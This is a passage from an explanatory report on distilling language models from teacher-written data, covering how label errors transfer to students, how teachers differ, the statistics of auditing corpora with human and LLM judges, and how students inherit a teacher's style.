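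Another experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that students mostly learned how to work through a problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on solutions to only 444 problems, all of which it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, so it could hardly have learned many new answers from them. Its scores on other problems still improved nearly as much as when it trained on 3,000 random problems.

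Adding wrong solutions can help when correct ones are scarce. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five mathematics tests after training on 512 correct solutions. Adding five times as many wrong solutions raised the average to 26.4%, although this also meant six times as much training. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

Correctness still has some value. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which reasoning that ended in wrong answers improved students, but comparable examples with correct answers improved them more. It also describes an experiment in which shuffling or deleting reasoning steps did more harm than wrong final answers. This fits the idea that students learn a good deal from the order and completeness of the steps.

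### When the student repeats the errors

Wrong answers did much more damage in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025), a paper on advising people who want to study abroad. The teacher, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote 2,676 conversations. A script created the opening questions by filling templates with random details, and some combinations made no sense, such as a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School. The teacher answered as if the degree existed and invented its entry requirements. Every conversation passed the automatic format check, and the other checks covered only duplicates and length, not facts.

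Hosen had an LLM judge grade 40 randomly chosen training answers, comparing disputed claims with outside sources. Eleven answers contained at least one clearly false or invented claim, or 16 if less certain errors are included. No person confirmed the judge's decisions, and the error rate could be higher or lower, as the medical judges' misses also suggest.

The student was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. On 50 new prompts, a judge that did not know which model wrote each answer preferred the original model 23 times and the fine-tuned one 9 times, with 18 ties. Hosen then checked the most sensitive disagreements against official sources and found four confident errors by the fine-tuned model, all on questions the original had answered correctly. One error was the claim that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health system,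 after six months. They are generally not eligible, and their visas require private health insurance.

All four kinds of error also appear in the training data. One training answer says that students in Australia may qualify for Medicare after 12 months. The student model said six months, so it had not copied that sentence. It may have learned the false rule that eligibility depends on length of stay, or it may have learned to give a specific number even when it had not learned one. Hosen cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning a model on facts it had not learned in pretraining made it more likely to invent other facts. If that happened here, even correct training answers could have done some harm.

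Hosen did not train a second student on corrected data, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The four errors are not a random sample, because they came from prompts on which the judge had given the two models different accuracy scores. A developer who relied only on automatic measures of similarity to Gemini's own answers could miss the problem, because the fine-tuned model scored higher on those measures than the original did.

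### Skills and facts

The results probably conflict because wrong answers do less harm when a model is learning a skill than when it is learning facts. This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared the two at the same error rate.

The student can learn useful habits from a math solution that goes wrong near the end, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking a result. It can apply those habits to other problems, where the same mistake may not recur. The student can't learn a comparable method from a sentence about who qualifies for Medicare. If the sentence is false, the student learns little except a false belief or a habit of making confident claims.

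The student's existing knowledge probably matters too. For facts, fine-tuning pulls the student's answers toward the teacher's, so it should help where the teacher is right more often than the student and harm where the teacher is right less often. Hosen's original model correctly answered the four questions that the fine-tuned model got wrong. For skills, the student can do much better than its labels. In the mathematics experiment, the students improved greatly on training problems for which every label was wrong.

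The medical corpus fits this account. Medicine depends heavily on facts, and the clinician had found factual errors in a tenth of the sample from the earlier version. Yet training on the revised corpus raised the average score of Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, from 48.4 to 54.6 on five medical tests. Gemma-3-27B, which started at 58.0, gained only 0.6 points. The weaker model apparently had more to learn from an imperfect teacher. Removing the part with human-written questions and labels hurt the students most, while removing any of the three generated parts usually made no clear difference. The human-written part may have mattered most because it most closely resembled the multiple-choice tests.

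Training on this corpus also did harm unrelated to factual errors. Four of the six students scored between 17.6 and 31.4 points lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit requirements. Training on mostly correct answers can therefore still weaken an ability that the examples do not exercise.

Skills and facts are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues also trained students on science questions, which need both, and again found little difference between training on correct answers and training on wrong ones. The long reasoning may have mattered more than the facts, or the wrong answers may have varied too much to teach one false belief. Developers have more reason to pay for checking short factual answers, because a consistent error would be the main thing a student learns from them.

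### Choosing a teacher

In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether students do equally well with different teachers when all the answers have passed the same correctness check. They used 1.89 million questions and three teachers, each of which answered a question repeatedly until its response passed. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's answers.

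| Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | Average training answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 65.9 | 3,757 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 79.4 | 62.2 | 93.9 | 59.6 | 4,197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9 | 52.8 | 95.8 | 57.0 | 3,785 |

Students' scores on AIME 2025 differed by almost 20 points depending on the teacher. The best and worst teachers' answers were about equally long on average, so average length does not explain the difference. AM-Thinking-v1's mathematics answers varied more in length, and the student trained on its answers later wrote short solutions to easy problems and long ones to hard problems. AM-Thinking-v1's answers were also the easiest for another language model to predict.

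Wrong answers could still pass the checks. A program verified mathematics results and ran up to ten tests on code, but a small language model graded the science answers, and a reward model graded general conversation. Some of the gap may come from errors that these checks missed. AM-Thinking-v1 is also the team's own model and, like the student, is based on Qwen2.5-32B, so its way of solving problems may have been unusually easy for the student to learn.

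OpenThoughts found that a weaker reasoner could be the better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 9 points on the coding test CodeElo and by 23 on JEEBench, a science test. But when Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B to answer the mathematics questions, the student averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for DeepSeek-R1's answers. For code questions the averages were 44.2 and 42.3, although an appendix gives 38.0 for the DeepSeek-R1 student, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Training on QwQ-32B's mathematics answers raised the student's mathematics score from 64.8 to 71.6 but lowered its coding score from 14.9 to 10.9. Students trained on answers from a third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only about 30.

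The same pattern appears in ordinary chat. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer 100,000 Magpie instructions and trained five small students (1.5 to about 4 billion parameters) on the answers. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Gemma-2-9b-it usually beat Gemma-2-27b-it, and Llama 3.1 70B beat Llama 3.1 405B. Larger teachers were not always worse, though, since Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was one of the two best overall.

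On a second set of instructions, GPT-4 was the worst of the seven teachers compared, scoring 5.7 against 16.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The tests may be partly responsible. GPT models chose the better of two answers, and Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers put its student at a disadvantage. A student that wins such comparisons writes answers the judge prefers, which are not necessarily more accurate.

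Selecting the best of several answers made less difference than the choice of teacher. Xu and colleagues drew five answers per instruction from Gemma-2-9b-it and scored them with a reward model. Using the highest-scoring answer raised two students' scores by 0.2 and 0.7 points compared with a single randomly drawn answer. Using the lowest-scoring answer lowered their scores by 1.7 and 1.6 points, so avoiding bad answers mattered more than finding the best one.

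Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of some large teachers to poor compatibility with small students, for which their answers may be too difficult. They measure compatibility by the student's average loss on a teacher's answers before training, where lower is better. Combining this loss with a reward model's score predicted which teachers would work best more accurately than almost all the other measures they tried. A developer can compute both without training a student, but neither replaces a check for errors. A student may assign a high probability to a false answer, especially if it already makes the same mistake as the teacher.

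## What can a spot audit establish about the labels?

A spot audit usually starts with a random sample, and the result depends partly on which items the sample happens to include. In the check of *Self-Instruct*, 108 of 200 items were valid in every part. That is 54%, but another 200 items would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how far the corpus's true share could plausibly be from the sample's. If *p̂* is the share of valid items in a random sample of *n*, the Wilson interval is

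$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 108 of 200, the center is 53.9% and the margin is 6.8 points, so the interval runs from about 47% to 61%. Halving its width would take about 800 items. The size of the corpus hardly matters, and 200 items reveal about as much about a corpus of 250,000 as about one of 10,000.

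*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) criticizes most projects for choosing their sample size without justification. It also warns against the simpler textbook interval, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which works badly when errors are rare. If a reader finds no errors in the sample, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the whole corpus is certain to be free of errors.

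A confidence interval does not account for a badly drawn sample. A program should pick the items from the finished corpus, after all the filters have run, and give every item the same chance of selection. An audit of just the first 200 rows of a file may cover only one source or an early round of generation.

### What a clean sample leaves open

If a share π of the items is wrong, the chance that *n* random items include none of them is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

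$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a spot audit finds no errors in 200 randomly sampled items, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the corpus's error rate, at 95% confidence. A corpus of 250,000 items, the size of the Evol-Instruct collection, could therefore still contain about 3,750 bad items.

The same expression gives the chance that a sample contains at least one example of a particular fault.

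| Share of items with the fault | 200 items read | 1,000 read | 3,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

A fault in 0.1% of 250,000 items affects 250 of them, which may be enough to teach the student a false rule. Someone who reads 200 items will probably not see any of the faulty ones. Even if they do see one, such as a wrong statement about health insurance, it looks like an isolated slip. Some faults are visible only across a whole corpus.

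### Sixteen answers to one question

Replication makes an audit less informative if the reader looks at several answers to the same question. A teacher that misunderstands a question may get all its answers wrong, so the second answer partly repeats what the first one revealed. The design effect measures the loss:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of answers read per question, and ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same question. The factor comes from the variance of a sum of *m* answers, which has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances. Each covariance is ρ times as large as a variance. If the answers were independent, the covariances would be zero.

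With 16 answers per question and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the design effect is 8.5. An audit of 320 answers to 20 questions is therefore about as precise as an audit of 38 independent answers. If 90% of the answers are correct, the margin of error is about 10 points, compared with 3 points for 320 independent answers.

A sample can contain many answers to the same question if it is a block of rows from a file that stores each question's answers together. An audit can easily avoid this by drawing questions at random and then one answer to each. If some questions have more answers than others, it should instead draw at random from the full list of answers, so that each answer has the same chance of selection. In a collection like OpenThoughts, with 1.2 million answers and 16 per question, 320 answers drawn from the full list would include less than one pair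 from the same question on average.

Reading a second answer to the same question can still be worthwhile when the question takes a long time to understand. At a correlation of 0.5, two answers count as 1.33 independent ones, so the second is worth reading if it takes less than a third of the time needed to read a new question and its answer.

Items from the same seed, template or document may also share faults. Klie and colleagues recommend drawing whole sentences when annotators have labeled individual words, because labels in one sentence often depend on each other. If an audit has to include related items, a cluster bootstrap gives a more realistic interval. It repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the sample, recalculates the result each time and measures how much the result varies. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for its test results because 400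 of its 959 questions came from the minimum-wage records of only 44 US jurisdictions.

### When the reader makes mistakes

Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, and that the reader catches 70% of the wrong ones but also objects to 5% of the correct ones. The audit then reports

$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 8.25\%$$

More than half of the answers reported as errors are correct. With these rates, the audit overstates the error rate when the true rate is below about 14% and understates it above that. If the same reader reported errors in 46% of a corpus, the true error rate would be about 63%.

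A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 reverses the calculation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, but it works for people as well. If *r* is the reported error rate, *s* the share of wrong labels that the reader catches and *f* the share of correct labels that the reader flags, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

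In the example, (0.0825 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) gives 5% again.

The correction removes the bias but widens the interval, because the standard error grows in proportion to 1/(*s* − *f*) (*Causal Judge Evaluation*, 2025). With 200 items, the margin grows from 3.8 points around the reported 8.25% to 5.9 points around the corrected 5%, so the audit can't rule out that the corpus has no errors.

That calculation also assumes the reader's two error rates are known exactly. Estimating *s* requires items known to be wrong, and 200 items from this corpus would contain only about ten. If the reader caught seven of those ten, the Wilson interval for *s* would run from 40% to 89%. With too few known cases, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an LLM judge that checked whether recommended products existed. For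 films, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three examples, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero.

A developer can get more known cases by planting errors in the sample. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the teacher's own, which would make the reader seem better at catching errors than they are.

The formula also requires a definite right answer. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. That is reasonable for a question like the capital of Turkey, but two competent doctors may disagree about whether an answer is too cautious, and averaging their verdicts doesn't show who is right. Reporting the error rate each reader found and how often the readers agreed is more informative.

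No correction helps if the reader can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Someone who can't follow a proof, for example, may accept correct and incorrect proofs equally often. Then *s* equals *f*, the denominator is zero, and reading more proofs doesn't help. The developer has to find a better reader, provide tools such as code, or ask about something the reader can judge, such as whether the answer has the requested format.

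### Dividing the corpus into groups

A simple random sample of 200 may contain only a few items on a small subject. In a stratified sample, the developer divides the corpus into groups and draws at random from each. To estimate a result for the whole corpus, the developer must then weight each group's result by its share of the corpus.

In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) used this approach to check labels written by a language model. CyberGym is a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. For each of its 1,507 tasks, the model had judged twice whether the description, the patch and the program versions all concerned the same defect. Its two verdicts matched for 1,400 tasks. Two reviewers independently read 90 of these tasks without seeing the verdicts.

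| Model's label | Tasks | Tasks read | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| The "fixed" version still contains a defect that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| The description and patch both point to another defect | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Only the description or only the patch is wrong | 19 | 7 | 0 |

Two errors in 90 tasks is 2.2%, but Ding and Wu had deliberately read a larger share of the small groups. Both errors were among the 25 tasks they read from the group of 149, so the weighted estimate is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, which is about 12 of the 1,400 tasks.

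Ding and Wu do not treat 0.85% as an upper bound, because the groups without observed errors may still contain some. For the largest group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the error rate, or about 85 tasks. If they had spread the 90 readings in proportion to group size, 73 would have come from this group, and finding no errors would have lowered the limit to about 4%. But only about ten would have come from the group where they found the errors.

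Weighting can matter even when almost every item passes. Before releasing their dataset, Wang, Chu and colleagues had two annotators check each of 150 items, and both approved 149. The annotators read 15 of 200 items in some groups but 50 of 192 in another, so the one failure could represent anywhere from 0.4% to 1.4% of the dataset, depending on its group.

### Reading the suspicious items first

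Random samples are a poor way to find rare problems. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI checked the labels for a system that detects harmful text. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the sampled user prompts, so 200 random prompts would have had an 8% chance of including one that involved it. For each category, the auditors instead read ten items that annotators had labeled as harmful and ten that a model had scored as more than 50% likely to be harmful.

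A sample like this can reveal which kinds of label go wrong, but it doesn't provide an error rate for the corpus. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped produce those labels. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each score five times and kept a new label if at least four runs agreed. Doctors then calculated the scores for 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most, without seeing either label. The new labels matched the doctors' answers in 74% of these cases and the old ones in 20%.

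The team estimates that at least 27% of the labels across the whole test set are probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes. They picked the most disputed cases for the audit, so its 80% rate of bad labels doesn't apply to the whole set. Choosing disputed cases also hides any mistake that GPT-4 and Gemini both made, because their labels would agree.

Developers can combine a random sample with a targeted one. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a model label 1,220 records of how programmers modify instruction files for AI agents. They audited a random 293 of these, plus all 35 with at least one label the model had marked as low-confidence. Ten records were in both sets, making 318 in total. They report agreement for all 318 together. Low-confidence records made up 11% of the audit but only 3% of the corpus, so pooling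 them probably makes the labels look slightly worse than they are. They could have avoided this by using the random 293 for the error rate and the others only to look for faults.

### Stopping early

If a developer only needs to decide whether a corpus is good enough to use, they can use acceptance sampling, which manufacturers have long used to check deliveries and which doesn't require a precise estimate of the error rate. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then sets how often the test may reject a corpus with the first or accept a corpus with the second.

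Suppose a label error rate of 2% is acceptable and 5% is not. One suitable plan is to read 308 items and accept the corpus if no more than ten are wrong. This plan accepts about 95% of corpora with 2% errors and about 10% of those with 5%. A corpus with 3.5% errors has a roughly even chance of being accepted, so the developer has to be comfortable with either decision when the error rate is between 2% and 5%.

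In a sequential plan, the reader checks after each item whether the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the corpus. The reader divides the probability of the results so far at a 5% error rate by their probability at a 2% error rate. Each wrong item multiplies this ratio by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. With the same error limits as before, the reader accepts the corpus when the ratio falls below 0.105 and rejects it when the ratio rises above 18.

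A corpus can pass after 73 correct items in a row. Each error raises the number of correct items required by about 29, and four errors within the first 28 items are enough to reject it. A corpus as faulty as Self-Instruct's would usually fail within about ten items.

Klie and colleagues tested such plans on two datasets with known errors, treating an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of news text with 6.4% faulty sentences, the sequential plan needed 92 sentences on average, while estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803. The second dataset, a collection of film reviews, had an error rate of 2.0%, between the two limits. There, a sequential plan with a cap on its length needed 462 items on average, compared with at least 992 for the estimate.

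The developer has to set the stopping rule in advance, because reading until the results look good and then calculating an ordinary confidence interval makes the corpus seem better than it is.

### What a full review found

To check an audit's estimate against the truth, someone has to read every item, which rarely happens. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes such a review of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. People had sorted the pages into 16 categories long before language models existed. Seven student volunteers reviewed every label over about two years, and the project lead went over every case they rejected or found unclear.

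In one audit of document labels, 10.5% were wrong, counting those on pages that fitted no category or more than one. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, which are easy to confuse with memos. A random sample of 200 documents would contain only about 12 letters, far too few to establish such a difference.

In an earlier audit, Larson and others read 16,000 pages from the training set and estimated an error rate of 8.1%, or 9.8% when they included pages with several valid labels. The full review found rates of 9.0% and 10.5% for the same set. The differences of 0.9 and 0.7 points are larger than the earlier estimate's sampling error of 0.4 points.

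Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some errors show up only after many examples. For instance, the reviewers gradually noticed that press releases appeared under both news articles and presentations. A confidence interval doesn't account for changes in a reader's standards during the audit, so it helps to write the criteria down first and reread some early items at the end.

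Larson and Leach also used the full review to test confident learning, an automatic method that trains a model on the labels and flags those that conflict with the model's predictions for pages it was not trained on. Depending on the model, it found only 10.5 to 22.8% of the labels that the reviewers had marked as wrong or unsure, and the most accurate model found the fewest. Of the labels it flagged, 40 to 57% were among those the reviewers had marked. It estimated that 2.0 to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, whereas the reviewers had found 11.8% in that part of the collection.

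The errors were frequent and followed patterns, so the models had learned them along with everything else. A student is likely to learn the mistakes its teacher makes every time in the same way. The student's loss can still help a developer choose items to read, but it can't replace the random sample.

### LLM judges as auditors

An LLM judge can read the whole corpus, which eliminates sampling error but not the judge's own errors. If it has the same error rates as the human reader above, it will give a precise estimate of 8.25% when the true rate is 5%.

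A judge related to the teacher may also accept mistakes that it would have made itself. Asking it again doesn't solve this, since the model had given the same verdict twice on both of the wrong labels that Ding and Wu found. It is harder to show with a small audit that judges favor related models. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it checked. It seemed slightly stricter with that model, but the difference was one item out of 14.

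The result can depend heavily on how the developer sets up the judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the model or the wording of the prompt could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points on business texts. The researchers also warn that a small average error can still distort a comparison. For example, if a judge misses more errors in long answers, a teacher that writes long answers will look better than it is.

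Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge with a random sample that a person has checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a convenient form:

$$\hat\pi = \bar y + \lambda\,(j_{\text{all}} - j_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *ȳ* is the error rate the person found in the sample, *j*_all is the share of the whole corpus the judge flags, and *j*_sample is the share of the sample it flags. λ sets how much weight the judge's flags get. Suppose the person finds errors in 6% of 200 items, and the judge flags 10% of those items but only 8.25% of the corpus. The sample evidently has a larger share of suspicious items than the corpus, so 6% is probably too high. With λ = 0.4, about the best value for this judge, the estimate becomes 5.3%.

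Even a badly biased judge does not bias the estimate, because its bias affects both *j*_all and *j*_sample and cancels out on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) adds that a well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the human readings alone.

The more closely the judge's verdicts match the person's, the more work the judge saves. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human readings needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to *R*², the squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts. If 5% of labels are wrong, a judge that catches 70% of errors and flags 5% of correct labels has an *R*² of only 0.27. With 200 human readings, that judge reduces the margin of error from about 3.0 to 2.6 percentage points. A judge that catches 90% of errors and flags 2% of correct labels has an *R*² of 0.61,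 so the developer would need fewer than half as many human readings as without a judge for the same precision.

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a more accurate judge, because it uses the human readings only to measure the judge's error rates. A condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that a judge equally reliable on right and wrong labels must be correct more than 85% of the time to improve on human reading alone. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the threshold rises to about 96%. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

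The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the developer wants to reuse items that people checked in another corpus. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the two corpora have different error rates, while Rogan–Gladen remains accurate as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. That condition may fail if the new questions are harder. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to reviews of scientific papers, describes a similar assumption as plausible but untested.

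With a fresh random sample, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice. Most versions assume that earlier results didn't influence which items people read, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer ones allow for such influence. People also have to label each item before seeing the judge's verdict. In the study of product recommendations, the form displayed the verdict, which probably pulled the human labels toward it. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and the correction leaves part of its bias in the estimate.

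## What is style drift, and can a reader of samples see it?

In a spot audit, a reader judges each item separately, for example as right or wrong. Style drift is harder to judge this way because it changes how often something happens across a corpus, and each item may still be acceptable. To measure it, a developer compares a feature, such as length or the presence of a bulleted list, between two sets of texts.

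| Drift | Typical change | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| From round to round | Instructions become longer and gain conditions | Average in the latest round minus the average in round 0, for the same seeds |
| From people to teacher | Stock phrases, lists and hedges become more common | Rate in the teacher's answers divided by the rate in people's answers to the same instructions |
| From teacher to student | The student picks up the teacher's habits | Share of the original gap between student and teacher that training closes |

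Using the same seeds or instructions on both sides matters, because otherwise a change of subject can look like a change of style.

Evol-Instruct builds the first kind of drift into its prompts. Four of them ask for 10 to 20 more words, so an instruction that goes through four such rewrites should gain 40 to 80. But rewriting doesn't always make text longer. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), models repeatedly revised scientific abstracts, and the text quickly settled into a concise form that further revision barely changed. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some chains of rephrasing kept changing while others began to alternate between a few versions. Training in a loop can also shorten answers, as *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found with models that fill in many tokens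 at once instead of writing from left to right.

### Students copy the teacher's manner

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much a student model learns from ChatGPT's answers beyond their style. Their students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The largest training set had 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. To measure style, they compared each student answer with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. They also compared pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity. The last column is calculated from their figures.

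| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |

The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 99% after only 20 million tokens of training data. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. In one published example, the student explained two learning algorithms using the same layout as ChatGPT (an overview, a list and a summary), but its explanation was completely wrong.

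Factual accuracy did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before training on the broad mix and 15 after. ChatGPT scored 31. Training on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised the score to 27. Answer format probably explains part of both the drop and the rise. The test requires an exact match, so a chatty answer can lose credit even when its facts are right, and training on short answers teaches the student to reply in the format the test accepts.

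Later results limit the conclusion to broad chat data and weak base models. In the Evol-Instruct ablations, LLaMA-13B was also trained on ChatGPT's answers, and it became much better at mathematics with evolved instructions than with Alpaca-style ones. The same teacher could therefore improve a skill when the instructions required it. In Tian and colleagues' comparison of teachers, long worked solutions helped newer student models even more.

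Gudibande and colleagues also argued that better base models would help more than further imitation, and the later successes did start from much better base models. Their warning still holds for facts. Hosen's study-abroad advising model imitated Gemini closely and made the same kinds of errors.

Copying a teacher's style can also be useful. The student models in Gudibande et al. produced less toxic text as they trained on more data, because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

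### Recognizing a teacher by its texts

If each model has its own style, a program should be able to identify which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on 1,000 others. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then made several altered versions of all the answers. For each version, they trained a new classifier and tested it on texts altered in the same way.

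| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The classifier could identify which model wrote most answers from word choice alone. ChatGPT favored "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". But the classifier also did well after another model reworded the answers, so they must differ in content too, such as in how much detail they include. A developer therefore can't remove a teacher's style from a corpus just by having another model paraphrase it.

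Student models pick up these differences from their teachers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, whose answers came from ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. They also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time. The choice of teacher evidently affected the students' style more than the choice of base model did.

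Work from 2026 uses this inheritance to identify a student's teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a student with an earlier model from the same family and measures which candidate teacher's texts the student assigns a higher probability than the earlier model does. The method identified the right teacher almost every time, though the paper focused on students that had a single teacher in their last stage of training. Other methods can fail when the real teacher is not among the candidates. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that an earlier classifier based on sentence structure always picks one of the candidates because it cannot reject them all.

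Inherited preferences can be too slight for a reader to notice. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the teacher had a deliberate hidden preference for certain words in certain contexts. A Llama student trained on 40,000 of its texts picked up the preference. A detector flagged about 80% of the student's texts, compared with 1.3 to 1.4% for students of a teacher without the preference. The next section covers traits that leave no visible sign in the text.

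Some students name the wrong developer as their maker. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer. When *STEMMA* (2026) pressed models about their identity, those that gave a wrong name mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These errors may come from teacher-written answers, but web pages also contain many chatbot transcripts, so a wrong name is weak evidence about the teacher. A correct name also proves little, because developers can train a model to give it. Four reasoning models in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) named the correct model family in 314 of 320 trials.

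### What single items hide

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories in *TinyStories* (2023), a dataset for training very small language models. Each prompt required three random words and sometimes other features, such as a bad ending, because the models otherwise produced very repetitive stories even at a high temperature. One published story had to include "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and no reader would object to its opening, "Once upon a time, in an ancient house".

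In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) counted phrases in a random tenth of the dataset and found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories. (Banayeeanzade and colleagues give this as the share that begin with the phrase, but the count covers it anywhere in a story.) Finke and colleagues also found the repetition reflected in the weights of a small student model trained on these stories, where the strongest link between tokens led from the start of the text to "once".

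Someone who reads ten of these stories in a row will see the phrase about six times and notice it. Rarer habits are much harder to spot. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 1% of answers in the first round and 3% in the fourth. A reader of 200 answers from each round would find it in about two answers from the first and six from the fourth, and the chance of a statistically significant difference is only about 30%. To raise that chance to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, the reader needs about 770 answers from each round, or 1,540 in total. A program can count the phrase in the whole corpus within minutes.

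The reader also has to know what to look for. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as naming a color. An unusual answer, such as "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender", means little by itself, but the same model tends to repeat it. The method used the pattern of answers to match 92 of 96 commercial endpoints to their advertised models.

### Checks on the whole corpus

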